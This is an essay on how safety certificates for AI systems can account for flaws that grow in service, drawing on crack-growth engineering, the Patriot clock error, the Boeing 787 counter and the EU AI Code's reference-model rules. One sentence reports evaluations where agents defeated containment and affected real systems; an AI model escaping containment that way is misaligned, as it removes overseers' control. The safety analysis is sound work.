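# Certifying AI System Safety When Flaws May Grow in Service: Acceptance Criteria and Their Limits

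## What a safety certificate claims and how a flaw can grow in software

A safety certificate is a formal finding that a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. A regulator, an outside auditor or the developer may issue it. It is based on an acceptance criterion, which is a rule, fixed before the evaluation, for deciding which findings allow the system into use. The evaluation happens on one day, but the system then spends months or years in service, which means all actual use after release and, for an AI company, its own internal use. The evidence for the certificate therefore comes from the start of the long period it covers.

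Structural engineers have worked with this difficulty for decades. Aircraft parts and pressure vessels contain cracks that lengthen under repeated load, and no inspection finds all of them. Engineers still certify these parts by claiming that no crack will grow long enough to break the part before the next inspection. This is a weaker claim than saying the part has no cracks, but they can support it.

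An AI system needs the same kind of claim, because nobody can show that it has no flaws. A flaw here is any property of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions of use, even if it has not done so yet. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the methods of critical-systems engineering to AI. They call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will never, or only very rarely, show certain harmful behaviours, and they want "very rarely" stated as a number, such as once in a million demands.

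A safety claim always concerns a system in particular surroundings, over a particular length of time. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. This is because hazards lie in the environment, and the same autopilot code may be harmless in one aircraft and deadly in another. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) define reliability as dependable performance "over a stated period and under stated operating conditions", and they count the evidence as valid only while those conditions stay materially the same.

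### The condition a certificate has to meet

Start with the worst flaw that could still be in the system after a clean inspection. Its size is the detectable size, the smallest flaw (or lowest failure rate) that the inspection finds with stated reliability. Anything smaller may have slipped through. Then add what that flaw could gain before anyone looks again. This is the growth rate, or how fast the flaw moves towards causing harm per unit of use or time, multiplied by the evaluation interval, the time or amount of use that may pass before the next evaluation. The sum has to stay below the failure limit, the size or rate at which the flaw causes unacceptable harm. For a crack, the failure limit is the critical size at which the part breaks. With d for the detectable size, g for the growth rate, T for the interval and L for the failure limit:

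d + g × T < L

Solving for the interval gives T < (L − d) / g. Nobody knows d, g or L exactly, so a careful certifier also keeps a safety margin m between the accepted level and the failure limit to cover error and unexpected growth. The interval can then be at most (L − m − d) / g.

The first term, d, is the largest flaw the inspector could have missed, which may be bigger than any flaw the inspector found. Suppose a method reliably finds cracks of 2 mm and an inspector finds none. The inspector still has to assume there is a crack of just under 2 mm in the worst possible place, and no number of clean results with the same method will bring d to zero. Multiplying g by T assumes steady growth. Cracks grow faster as they lengthen, so engineers replace the product with a calculation of crack growth starting from d.

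For many flaws in AI systems, "size" is a failure rate, the share of uses in which the system does the harmful thing. The condition has the same form, but d is now the lowest failure rate that the tests would reliably have detected.

Acceptance criteria differ in how much of this inequality they use. A reference-based standard accepts a system by comparing it with a fixed limit, a sample or an already accepted system, without using g or T. A growth-based assessment works out whether a flaw could reach the failure limit before the next inspection. Engineers call forms of it fitness-for-service or damage tolerance. If g were always zero, a growth-based assessment would add nothing and a certificate could last for ever. There is a well-known argument that g is zero for software.

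### The objection that software does not wear out

One argument against putting an expiry date on a software safety certificate is that code does not fatigue as metal does. A program executes the same instructions on its ten-thousandth run as on its first, so any mistake in it was there on the day of the evaluation and will be no bigger five years later. On this view, software needs one thorough test, and engineers carried the expiry date over from bridges and boilers without good reason.

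The premise is correct, but the argument overlooks the difference between a fault and the error it produces. Bloomfield and Rushby take three terms from dependability engineering. A fault is the cause of trouble, such as a design mistake. An error is an incorrect value in the system's internal state. A failure is a departure from specified or expected behaviour. In fixed code the fault stays constant, but the error it produces can grow with every hour of running until it is large enough to cause a failure.

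The objection holds only for a program that runs unchanged, keeps nothing from one use to the next, and meets the same mix of inputs in the same surroundings. Even then, a certifier who cares about total harm has to limit the amount of use, because the expected number of failures rises with use even if the failure rate stays constant. If such a program has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each independent use, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n, which is about 63 per cent after a million uses.

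Most software that people rely on does not fit that description, because four things can change while the fault stays the same. The first is the system's state, which is everything it carries from one step of use to the next, such as a clock reading, the text of a conversation, stored memory or changed weights. The second is its inputs, which change when users ask for things the testers never tried. The third is its surroundings. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. The fourth is the system itself, which can change through an update or, in some newer designs, through training on its own experience.

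### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery protecting the air base there did not engage the Scud. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, investigated. Its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a calculation in the battery's control computer that became less accurate the longer the computer ran.

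When a Patriot's radar detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the software predicts where the object should appear next and processes radar returns only from that region, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the software treats it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time since start-up in whole tenths of a second, then converted that count into a number with a fractional part using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so the result was slightly too small. The error was about a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth of a second counted, so it grew for as long as the computer ran.

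| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told the GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent or more, so that was the failure limit. The growth rate was available from data recorders that Israeli crews had attached to their batteries. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the crews' finding that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours of running. The shift grew linearly, at 2.5 percentage points an hour, so it reached 50 per cent after about 20 hours.

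Switching the system off and on was a remedy with no equivalent in metal except replacing the part. It took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so the first term of the inequality was also zero after each reboot. The inequality then reduces to 2.5 × T < 50, or T < 20 hours. Rebooting every twelve hours would have kept the shift at or below 30 per cent and taken at most three minutes a day.

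The GAO found that Army officials had not used the Israeli data to calculate how long a Patriot could run before it became ineffective. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for 8 or more hours continuously. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February the Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it gave no figure because officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose targets. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, about five times the limit, when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

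This was partly a bug that testing had missed. A 20-hour run against simulated Scuds would have exposed it, and the Army did carry out an endurance test afterwards. But for two weeks from 11 February, the Army knew that the error was growing and had the numbers to calculate when it would become fatal, yet the crews had no limit on running time.

The original design had contained such a limit, though no one had written it down. Its designers meant the Patriot to move about Europe, operating for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stood in permanent positions and faced missiles at about Mach 5. The shift of the gate was proportional to the target's speed as well as to running time, so the same fault grew two and a half times as fast. If the gate had the same width, a target at Mach 2 would have escaped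 it only after some 50 hours instead of 20. Because the batteries no longer moved, the shift was also no longer reset regularly.

The 20 per cent shift at 8 hours is an example of a failure precursor, an observable event or condition that makes a later failure more likely and that people can count before the failure occurs. It was found through post-deployment monitoring, the collection and analysis of evidence about a system after release (EU law calls it post-market monitoring). The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had decided against external ones because they feared they might shut the system down unexpectedly. That fear may have been reasonable, but without recorders the US Army depended on another army's measurements to learn how its own equipment was behaving.

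### A counter in the Boeing 787

In 2015 the FAA dealt with a comparable flaw by setting a maximum time between shutdowns, which the Patriot crews had lacked. The Boeing 787 has four main generator control units, which serve the generators on its engines. Each unit has a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then goes into a failsafe mode. If a crew powered up all four units at the same time, all four will fail together and the airplane will lose all its alternating current, even in flight. Boeing found this in laboratory testing. The FAA's order, in the Federal Register (2015), required operators to switch off the airplane's electrical power at least every 120 days. It affected 28 airplanes on the US register, and the FAA put the cost at one hour of labour, or 85 dollars, each time.

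In terms of the inequality, the count is zero after each power-down and grows by one day per day, and the failure limit is 248 days. The counter was probably a signed 32-bit integer that ticked a hundred times a second, which would overflow after 248.55 days, but the FAA did not describe it. The FAA also did not explain why it chose 120 days. With that interval, an operator who misses one power-down and carries out the next on schedule reaches day 240, eight days short of the limit.

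Unlike the Patriot's clock error, the 787's flaw has no gradual symptoms. The generators work as well on day 247 as on day 1, and an engineer who monitored only their output would see nothing wrong until the power failed. The useful warning sign is the number of days since the last power-down. Redundancy doesn't help when the units start together, because all four copies of the counter reach the same number at the same time. Units running identical software are not independent, so the usual argument that several are unlikely to fail at once does not apply.

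The FAA called its order interim action because Boeing was already working on new software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that order and gave operators of the affected airplanes, by then 55 on the US register, 12 months from 20 November 2018 to install the new software. Until they installed it on an airplane, they had to keep powering that airplane down every 120 days. For more than three years, airplanes with a known and potentially catastrophic software flaw carried passengers legally, because the regulator knew how fast the flaw grew and had ordered a reset well before it became dangerous.

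Growth-based assessment of software gets no better than in these two cases. They are unusually clear because the quantity that grew was a count of elapsed time, so its growth rate was known almost exactly. AI systems rarely contain anything that grows so regularly.

### Models, systems and the documents that cover them

A model is a trained program, a large set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. People use it as part of a system, which Pan and colleagues describe as the model together with its data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems. An agent is a system that plans a sequence of actions and carries them out with software tools, retaining state as it works and changing things outside itself. A model with frozen weights is fairly close to software that does not wear out, but the agent a company builds around it changes in use because its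 memory fills, its permissions change, and its past actions become part of what it works from. Harm can also occur before public release. Pan and colleagues cite cyber evaluations, run with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off, in which agents defeated their nominal containment or used an available way out to affect real systems.

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, including benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and uplift studies, which measure how much the model helps people do something dangerous. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release the model under their safety framework, a document that sets out in advance which levels of risk or capability call for which safeguards. This framework is the closest thing most AI companies have to an acceptance criterion. A decision to release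 under it is a certificate in the sense used here, although the developer issues it to itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby examined corporate and national frameworks as of 2024 and found only weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming. None of the frameworks provided for strongly assured "guards", separate components that check the AI's behaviour while it runs. The frameworks relied instead on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby said "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), drawing on assessments of the leading companies, reported that almost none of them had defined an acceptable level of risk. Without a value for the failure limit L, no evaluation result can satisfy or violate the inequality.

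Several developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have turned to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. In the industries where it originated, engineers begin the safety case during development and update it until the system is decommissioned. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the versions written for advanced AI concentrate on the moment of release. They argue that such a case presents a system as safe because its developer could not find problems with it at deployment, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it got through a test without crashing.

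A case of the kind they describe contains a long argument about d in the inequality but little about g × T. The criticism is fair to much of this work, though perhaps not all of it. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI safety cases come with plans for monitoring after release, and that one influential framework, by Clymer and colleagues, ties its argument to a specific "deployment window". A case that also estimated what could grow during that interval would have most of what a growth-based assessment needs.

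The most detailed official text on these matters is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's drafters say they assumed this would mean about 5 to 15 developers. A developer that signs commits to writing a Safety and Security Framework with risk acceptance criteria, assessing each model against those criteria before placing it on the market, and continuing the assessment afterwards. The developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable, but, as CSET notes, the Code requires it to choose beforehand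 and does not let it adjust its tolerance when a release is due.

Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with the Commission due to start enforcing them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

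Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Complying with that standard, rather than with a code, brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that the developer complies. According to the Code's own statement of objectives, adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET gives adherence more legal weight than either text does, writing that signatories already enjoy the presumption.

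The Code also differs from the FAA in what it covers. Its safety chapter applies to models and expressly excludes AI systems, although under its recitals developers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture and other software that a model may be built into. A developer can freeze a model's weights and to that extent specify what it has evaluated. But memory, tools and permissions belong to the system around the model, which another company may have built and may change after the developer finishes its assessment.

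## Accepting a system by comparison with a fixed reference

The usual way to accept a part or a system is to compare it with something already accepted as good enough. The reference may be a table of limits, a picture, an older system with a good record or, for AI, an earlier model. Such a comparison is easy to make because it leaves out the growth rate g and the interval T, so any protection against growth has to come from how long people have used the reference and under what conditions.

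### Weld limits and the X-ray film

Every weld has irregularities, such as pores left by gas, slag left by flux, cracks, or places where the metal did not fuse. A fabrication code therefore needs a rule about which irregularities are acceptable. *The Effect of Repair Welds on Service Performance* (Slater, 1983), a literature survey for the American Institute of Steel Construction, traces the first such rules to the American petroleum industry. The committees that wrote them knew little about which irregularities weakened a structure, so they described good workmanship and added what they knew about welds that had lasted in service. Engineers call the resulting limits workmanship standards.

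Then industrial radiography arrived, and the films showed large irregularities in most welds. Many of these irregularities were far larger than those that had caused some dramatic recent failures, yet no worse than those in old structures that had stood for years. Some authorities ordered welders to repair everything that appeared on the film. Most could not tell which irregularities mattered and set arbitrary acceptance levels. In 1983 Slater still thought that most acceptance levels only described what an average welder could achieve with reasonable care. The American structural welding code of the time, for example, let the weld metal between two plates stand up to 3.2 mm above their surface. For bridges, it supplied diagrams of radiographs that inspectors could compare with their own films.

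Radiography also influenced which irregularities the codes limited. Pores and slag let more radiation through than solid steel does, so they show up well. A crack is thin and usually appears only if its plane lies within a few degrees of the beam. According to *Engineering Critical Analyses to BS 7910* (Wiesner, Maddox and colleagues, 2000), the codes had quite specific rules for the length of slag and the density of pores, both of which are relatively harmless. Cracks and unfused joints are more dangerous, but inspectors could miss them on film and had even more trouble measuring them, so a weld could be rejected for harmless pores while a cracked one was accepted.

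Both papers give an estimate that unnecessary repairs raised construction costs by up to 10 per cent, and Slater adds that late delivery and other knock-on effects could cost ten times as much as the repairs.

Some repairs made the structure worse. Welders often repair a joint in more awkward conditions than those in which it was first made. Slater describes a series of trials by a researcher named Volkov in which every test ended with more known irregularities after the repair than before it. At Fawley in England, in February 1952, a large oil tank burst while engineers were filling it with water to test it. Inspectors had earlier cut small boat-shaped samples out of its welds to look for cracks, and welders had filled the grooves. The fracture started at one of those fillings. In December 1965 the drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank in the North Sea and thirteen people died. Some of the broken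 bars that had held it up contained cracked repairs to gouges, and the cracks were much more severe than the gouges had been. (The steel was also too brittle for the temperatures, so the repairs were not the whole cause.)

Such cases should not carry too much weight, because Slater concludes that most repair welds perform satisfactorily and go unreported. The International Institute of Welding collected 98 reports of fatigue failures between 1954 and 1979, and none listed a weld repair as a contributing cause. In ordinary welded structures, bad design or unforeseen service conditions accounted for about three quarters of the failures.

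There is also a good case for workmanship codes. An inspector can apply one with a film and a ruler, two inspectors will usually reach the same answer, and a contractor who is behind schedule has little room to dispute the result. The limits also draw on long experience of what has held up. Even harmless pores are useful evidence, because they suggest dirty metal or careless work, and a foreman who learns of them early can correct the cause before a worse flaw appears. Calculating whether a particular flaw is dangerous takes expertise in stress, materials and inspection, and Slater admits that it sometimes costs more than the repair. TWI (formerly the Welding Institute) describes the limits as "somewhat arbitrary" and notes that a structure which fails them is not necessarily at risk. That is a reason to calculate before repairing, but hardly a reason to abolish the limits. According to Wiesner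 and colleagues, a 1968 paper proposed that engineers knew enough to base acceptance on fitness for purpose instead, an idea that led to the present British guide, BS 7910.

Better inspection would not fix acceptance criteria that ignore how fast flaws grow, as one case in Slater's survey shows. After three years in the North Sea, a semi-submersible vessel had fatigue cracks in some of its joints. In theory, a good repair would have lasted another three years. The repairs met the acceptance criteria for those joints but cracked again within months. Investigators blamed the poor working conditions on site. The flaws the welders left were small enough to pass, but they grew much faster than anyone expected.

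### Railways and human drivers

A whole working system can also serve as the reference. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that wants to make a significant change to a railway can show that the risks are acceptable in three ways. It can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the changed system with a similar one, or estimate the risk explicitly. The company chooses the method, and the independent body that checks its work must not impose one.

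The regulation sets four requirements for a "reference system". It must have been proven acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, similar operational conditions, and a similar environment. A door mechanism that has worked safely for ten years on an underground line would be a poor reference for high-speed trains in northern winters. If the reference qualifies, the company may treat the risks covered by the reference as acceptable without estimating them. Where the new system differs from the reference, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, or add safety measures.

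These requirements do much more than a weld table does, because load, climate and pattern of use largely determine how quickly a part wears and how much damage it can tolerate. A company that matches these conditions also partly matches the growth rate and the failure limit.

For automated cars, the reference is the human driver. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German government wrote that licensing such cars was unjustifiable unless they promised less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the German car industry in particular has used this as its guide to acceptable safety. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a similar test in June 2026, in a regulation that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. According to UN News (2026), the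 regulation requires automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

How hard a human benchmark is to meet depends on which driver it describes. An average over all drivers includes drunk ones, so beating it is easier than matching a sober and attentive person. A related UN draft from January 2026 refers to "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). That standard is higher but harder to measure, because accident statistics are not broken down by how careful the driver was.

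Koopman and Widen show that the simple comparison can mislead. In Pennsylvania the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest type of road and the most dangerous. A company whose cars kept to the safe roads could look five times better than the average driver without driving any better. They also describe a "risk subsidy". If a maker fits its automated cars with automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack, those cars may have fewer fatal crashes than the average car even when switching on the automated driver makes them more dangerous. A total can also hide a new kind of failure. If deaths fell by half but every remaining victim was a child getting on or off a school bus, few people would accept the result.

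Rare harms are also hard to compare because they take so many miles to measure. US roads see about one death per 74 million miles. A fleet would have to cover some 220 million miles without a death before its maker could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no worse than this average. The maker will probably update the software more than once during that time, and Koopman and Widen regard combining miles driven by different versions as an open problem. They also point out that using one computer driver in every car creates a common cause of failure. A bad update can make a whole fleet worse at once, which does not happen with millions of human drivers. The human reference is more stable than the new system, and a comparison made at approval will not reveal this. The UN rules address the difficulty separately. UN News says that manufacturers must monitor and report performance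 on the road, and that each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

### An earlier model as the reference

The EU's Code of Practice allows a developer to compare a new AI model with an earlier one. The procedure is in Appendix 2 of the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. A developer follows it separately for each systemic risk, such as humans losing control of a model or a model helping with large cyber-attacks.

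The developer first chooses a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the Code presumes if the developer built the model itself. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

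After identifying the new model's risks, the developer compares the model with the reference. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of the abilities relevant to the risk. A higher score counts against it because more capable models can do more damage. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. It must know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and it must leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference.

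A model that meets these conditions counts as a "similarly safe or safer model". Four duties then fall away, wholly or for the risk in question:

| Duty under the Code | Effect of the status |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model as part of the full risk assessment | Falls away for that risk |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Falls away for that risk |
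| Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | Falls away if the model has the status for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the model's report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Falls away |

The developer must still write a report on the model and justify the comparison in it. The developer must also monitor the model after release, report serious incidents, and update the report if the model's capabilities, tools or uses change materially. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or carry out everything it skipped.

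Some relief of this kind is sensible, because a developer that releases a smaller and weaker version of a model it has already assessed would learn little from repeating the full assessment. A new flagship model will usually outscore its predecessors and fail the comparison, so the relief will probably go mostly to weaker models.

Still, the Code is more lenient than the railway regulation. A railway reference must have proved itself in use, whereas an AI model from before 10 July 2025 can qualify by its age, so long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. A railway company that relies on a reference still needs an independent assessment, but an AI developer that does so no longer needs outside evaluators. The most serious loss is probably the six-monthly report, the chapter's only fixed deadline for reassessing a particular model after release. Even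 without the exemption, that deadline lapses if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. A model with the new status for every risk can stay in service indefinitely without reassessment unless some event prompts one, so T in the inequality no longer has an upper limit.

Light-weight benchmarks are quick and repeatable, and they measure well what a model can do in short, separate tasks. But their scores would not show a flaw that develops over weeks of use, just as X-ray film does not show a crack at the wrong angle.

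### Marginal risk over what already exists

A developer can also use the tools people already have as the reference and argue from marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds. On this argument, withholding a model prevents nothing if anyone can already download another that gives the same help with writing malware. Let R₀ be the risk without the new model and R₁ the risk with it. The criterion accepts the model if R₁ − R₀ is small, however large R₀ may be.

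The argument works where its premise is true. The Code's safety chapter contains one rule of this kind. Developers normally have to protect a model's weights from theft, but not if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anybody can download, because a thief would gain nothing worth having. A model that only equals the downloadable one still needs protection.

Marginal risk needs much more support as a general reason for releasing a model. "The same help" has to mean help that is as easy to get, as cheap and as reliable, that is available to the same people, and that has no stronger safeguards. A search engine that returns scattered pages on a dangerous subject does not give the same help as a model that answers follow-up questions. The argument also applies only to misuse. Someone who wants malware can switch from one tool to another, but a customer whose files are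 deleted by an agent is harmed even if a rival's agent would have deleted them too.

R₀ also rises over time, because each model that passes becomes one of the existing tools with which developers compare the next. Two companies can each cite the other's latest release. This does little harm in the rule about theft, because a developer cannot recall weights that the public has downloaded, and guarding a weaker model would achieve nothing. If regulators applied the same reasoning to every release, no level of risk would require them to refuse one.

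A developer that follows the Code cannot base its whole case on marginal risk, at least for the four risks that the Code names: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these risks, it must set measurable risk tiers based on what its own model can do. It may study rival models as part of its evidence, but a rival's model will rarely qualify as a safe reference model because the developer would need all the information needed to assess it fully, including its weights.

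### What the new system must share with the reference

Suppose that a reference system has been in service for a period Tᵣ without reaching its failure limit. With the subscript r for the reference, and leaving the safety margin aside:

dᵣ + gᵣ × Tᵣ < Lᵣ

A new system can inherit this result if d ≤ dᵣ, g ≤ gᵣ, T ≤ Tᵣ and L ≥ Lᵣ. Its flaws must start no larger and grow no faster, it must serve for no longer before the next evaluation, and it must be able to tolerate at least as much. If all four conditions hold, then d + g × T is at most dᵣ + gᵣ × Tᵣ, which is below Lᵣ and therefore below L. (One reference system that survived may have been lucky, so a certifier would want a record from many.)

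A comparison of test results covers only the condition on d. The railway requirements about operation and environment help with g and L. Neither those requirements nor Appendix 2 of the Code includes a condition on T. If the reference has two years of good service, that supports a claim about two years, so a five-year certificate needs other evidence for the last three.

The Patriot battery at Dhahran violated the conditions on T and g without any change to its software, because it ran longer and faced faster targets than its designers had planned. Comparing it with an identical battery in Europe, both freshly started, would have shown no difference.

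The same thing can happen with two AI models. Suppose a reference model, A, and a new model, B, each take a harmful action in 1 of every 10,000 test tasks, and the developer's failure limit is 10 in 10,000. A starts every task afresh, but B has persistent memory, so it keeps notes from one task to the next, and some of them are wrong. Suppose these wrong notes raise B's rate of harmful actions by 0.5 per 10,000 tasks with each week of use. Every test task starts with an empty memory, so the two models score the same and B passes.

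After t weeks, B's rate is 1 + 0.5t harmful actions per 10,000 tasks. It reaches the limit of 10 after 18 weeks ((10 − 1) / 0.5 = 18) and is 27 after a year. If each model handles 10,000 tasks a week, A will take about 52 harmful actions in the year and B about 728. These numbers are invented, and real growth need not be steady, but the release-day scores would be the same whether B's rate rose by 0.5 a week, by 5 or not at all.

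A certifier who knew the growth rate could accept B instead of rejecting it, on condition that the operator clears the memory every 12 weeks, by which time B's rate would have reached 7. This is the same remedy as rebooting the Patriot, and it requires knowing the growth rate, which the comparison with A does not provide.

Under the Code, a careful developer could decline to treat B as a similarly safe model, because memory might create a materially different way of causing harm. But the developer would have to foresee this effect, because the benchmarks will not reveal it. Often another company adds the memory after the model's release. The developer must then update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the new use undermines its case for the model's safety, which requires it to know about that use.

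### Ten small steps from the last accepted model

Developers replace their models often, and the easiest comparison is with the previous model. Suppose a rule accepts any model up to 10 per cent riskier than the last accepted one, because the tests cannot distinguish so small a difference from chance. If every model is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, all of them pass, but the risk after n replacements is 1.1ⁿ times the original, which is 1.61 times after five replacements, 2.14 after eight and 2.59 after ten.

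Real models may not use the whole allowance, and a safer one would bring the figure down again. But a rule that allows every small increase does nothing to counter other pressures that raise risk, such as customers' demand for more capable models.

Small increases are also the hardest to detect. Suppose a flaw appears in 1 task in 10,000, and the developer uses a test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and catches a real increase 80 per cent of the time. The developer would have to run about 13 million tasks on each model to detect a 10 per cent increase, but only about 100,000 on each to detect a rise to 2.6 times the original rate, which is the result of ten successive 10 per cent increases. Ten comparisons, each with the previous model, could therefore all miss a rise that one comparison with the first model would show clearly.

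To keep small increases in risk from compounding, the developer compares each new model with the first accepted model instead of the latest. With the same 10 per cent allowance, the tenth replacement can then be at most 1.1 times as risky as the original, apart from errors in the tests.

EU railway law includes a version of this. A company may skip the full risk process for a change it judges not significant, so it could avoid the process by dividing a large change into many small ones. The European Commission (2009) addressed this in the predecessor of the current regulation by advising companies to judge together all changes to the same part of the railway since the last full assessment. The current regulation calls this criterion "additionality" and has companies take account of all recent safety-related changes that they judged not significant.

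The AI Code's protection against drift is less clear. A reference model released after 10 July 2025 must have undergone the full risk assessment. When a similarly safe model loses its reference, the developer may have to complete the parts of that assessment it skipped. This suggests that a similarly safe model has not undergone the full assessment and so cannot become a reference for others, which would prevent a chain of references. But the appendix does not state this outright, and a developer could argue that an assessment with permitted omissions is still complete. The AI Office could settle the point with one sentence of guidance.

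Maintaining a fixed baseline takes a lot of work. The developer has to keep an old model working and run each new test on it too, since scores from different tests are not comparable. As new models become more capable, nearly all of them will fail the comparison and need a full assessment, including some whose better safeguards make them safer overall. The old model also becomes less relevant. If people used it to answer questions but use its successor to run software for days at a time, the shared operating conditions that made the comparison valid are gone. And if the original decision to accept the baseline was a mistake, every later comparison repeats it. Any fixed baseline would therefore benefit from the railway requirement that a reference must still qualify for approval today.

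Eventually the old reference becomes unusable, and the certifier has to make a full assessment and adopt a new reference. The new reference has to meet a failure limit set independently of the old model. If the certifier accepts it only because it is close to the old reference, the change is just another 10 per cent step.

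## Accepting a flaw by calculating how fast it will grow

When engineers have no suitable reference to compare a cracked part with, they can calculate how long it will take to fail and inspect it again well before then. Aircraft engineers call this damage tolerance, while those who look after pipelines, pressure vessels and offshore platforms call it fitness for service or engineering critical assessment.

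### From one inspection to the next

When inspection has found no crack, the calculation starts by assuming one, whose size depends on the inspection method. *Reliability-Based Damage Tolerance Framework for Achieving Highly Reusable Launch Systems* (Shimizu, Goyal and colleagues) explains that engineers in the space industry commonly assume a flaw at least as large as the smallest one that the method finds with 90 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence. If they do not know where the crack might be or which way it might run, they must assume the worst place and the worst angle. If an inspector has measured a real crack, they use its dimensions instead.

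Next comes the critical size. A crack concentrates stress at its tip, and engineers measure the effect with the stress intensity factor, K:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here a is the depth of the crack in metres, σ is the stress in the part away from the crack in megapascals (MPa), and Y is a number that depends on the shape of the crack and the part. The part breaks when K reaches the metal's fracture toughness, K_c, which laboratories measure by breaking cracked specimens. Setting K equal to K_c and solving for a gives the critical size:

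a_c = (1/π) × (K_c / Yσ)²

With a toughness of 63 MPa√m, a peak stress of 200 MPa and Y = 1.12, the critical crack size is about 25 mm. A part can also fail because the crack leaves too little sound metal to carry the load, so modern procedures check for both.

The engineer then calculates the life, which is the number of load cycles the assumed crack would take to grow to the critical size. A cycle is one loading and unloading, such as a take-off and landing. The engineer sets the inspection interval as a fraction of that life. *MIL-STD-1798C*, a US military standard, requires repeat inspections at or before half the life from the detectable size to the critical size. Inspecting at this interval gives inspectors at least two chances to find a crack after it becomes detectable and before it breaks the part.

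The interval between inspections also depends on how easily people would notice the damage. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, which sets out US Air Force practice, gives intervals for structures built to survive the loss of one member. The interval is ten flights if somebody walking round the aircraft would see the damage, a year if finding it takes a special visual inspection, and half the remaining life if it takes a depot inspection.

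After each clean inspection, the calculation restarts from the detectable size, so a part can stay in service for many intervals. This stops working when a structure has cracks in many places, because neighbouring cracks can join up and a calculation for a single crack does not allow for that. Under *MIL-STD-1798C*, inspections are no longer enough to ensure safety once such widespread damage begins.

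### How engineers came to accept cracks

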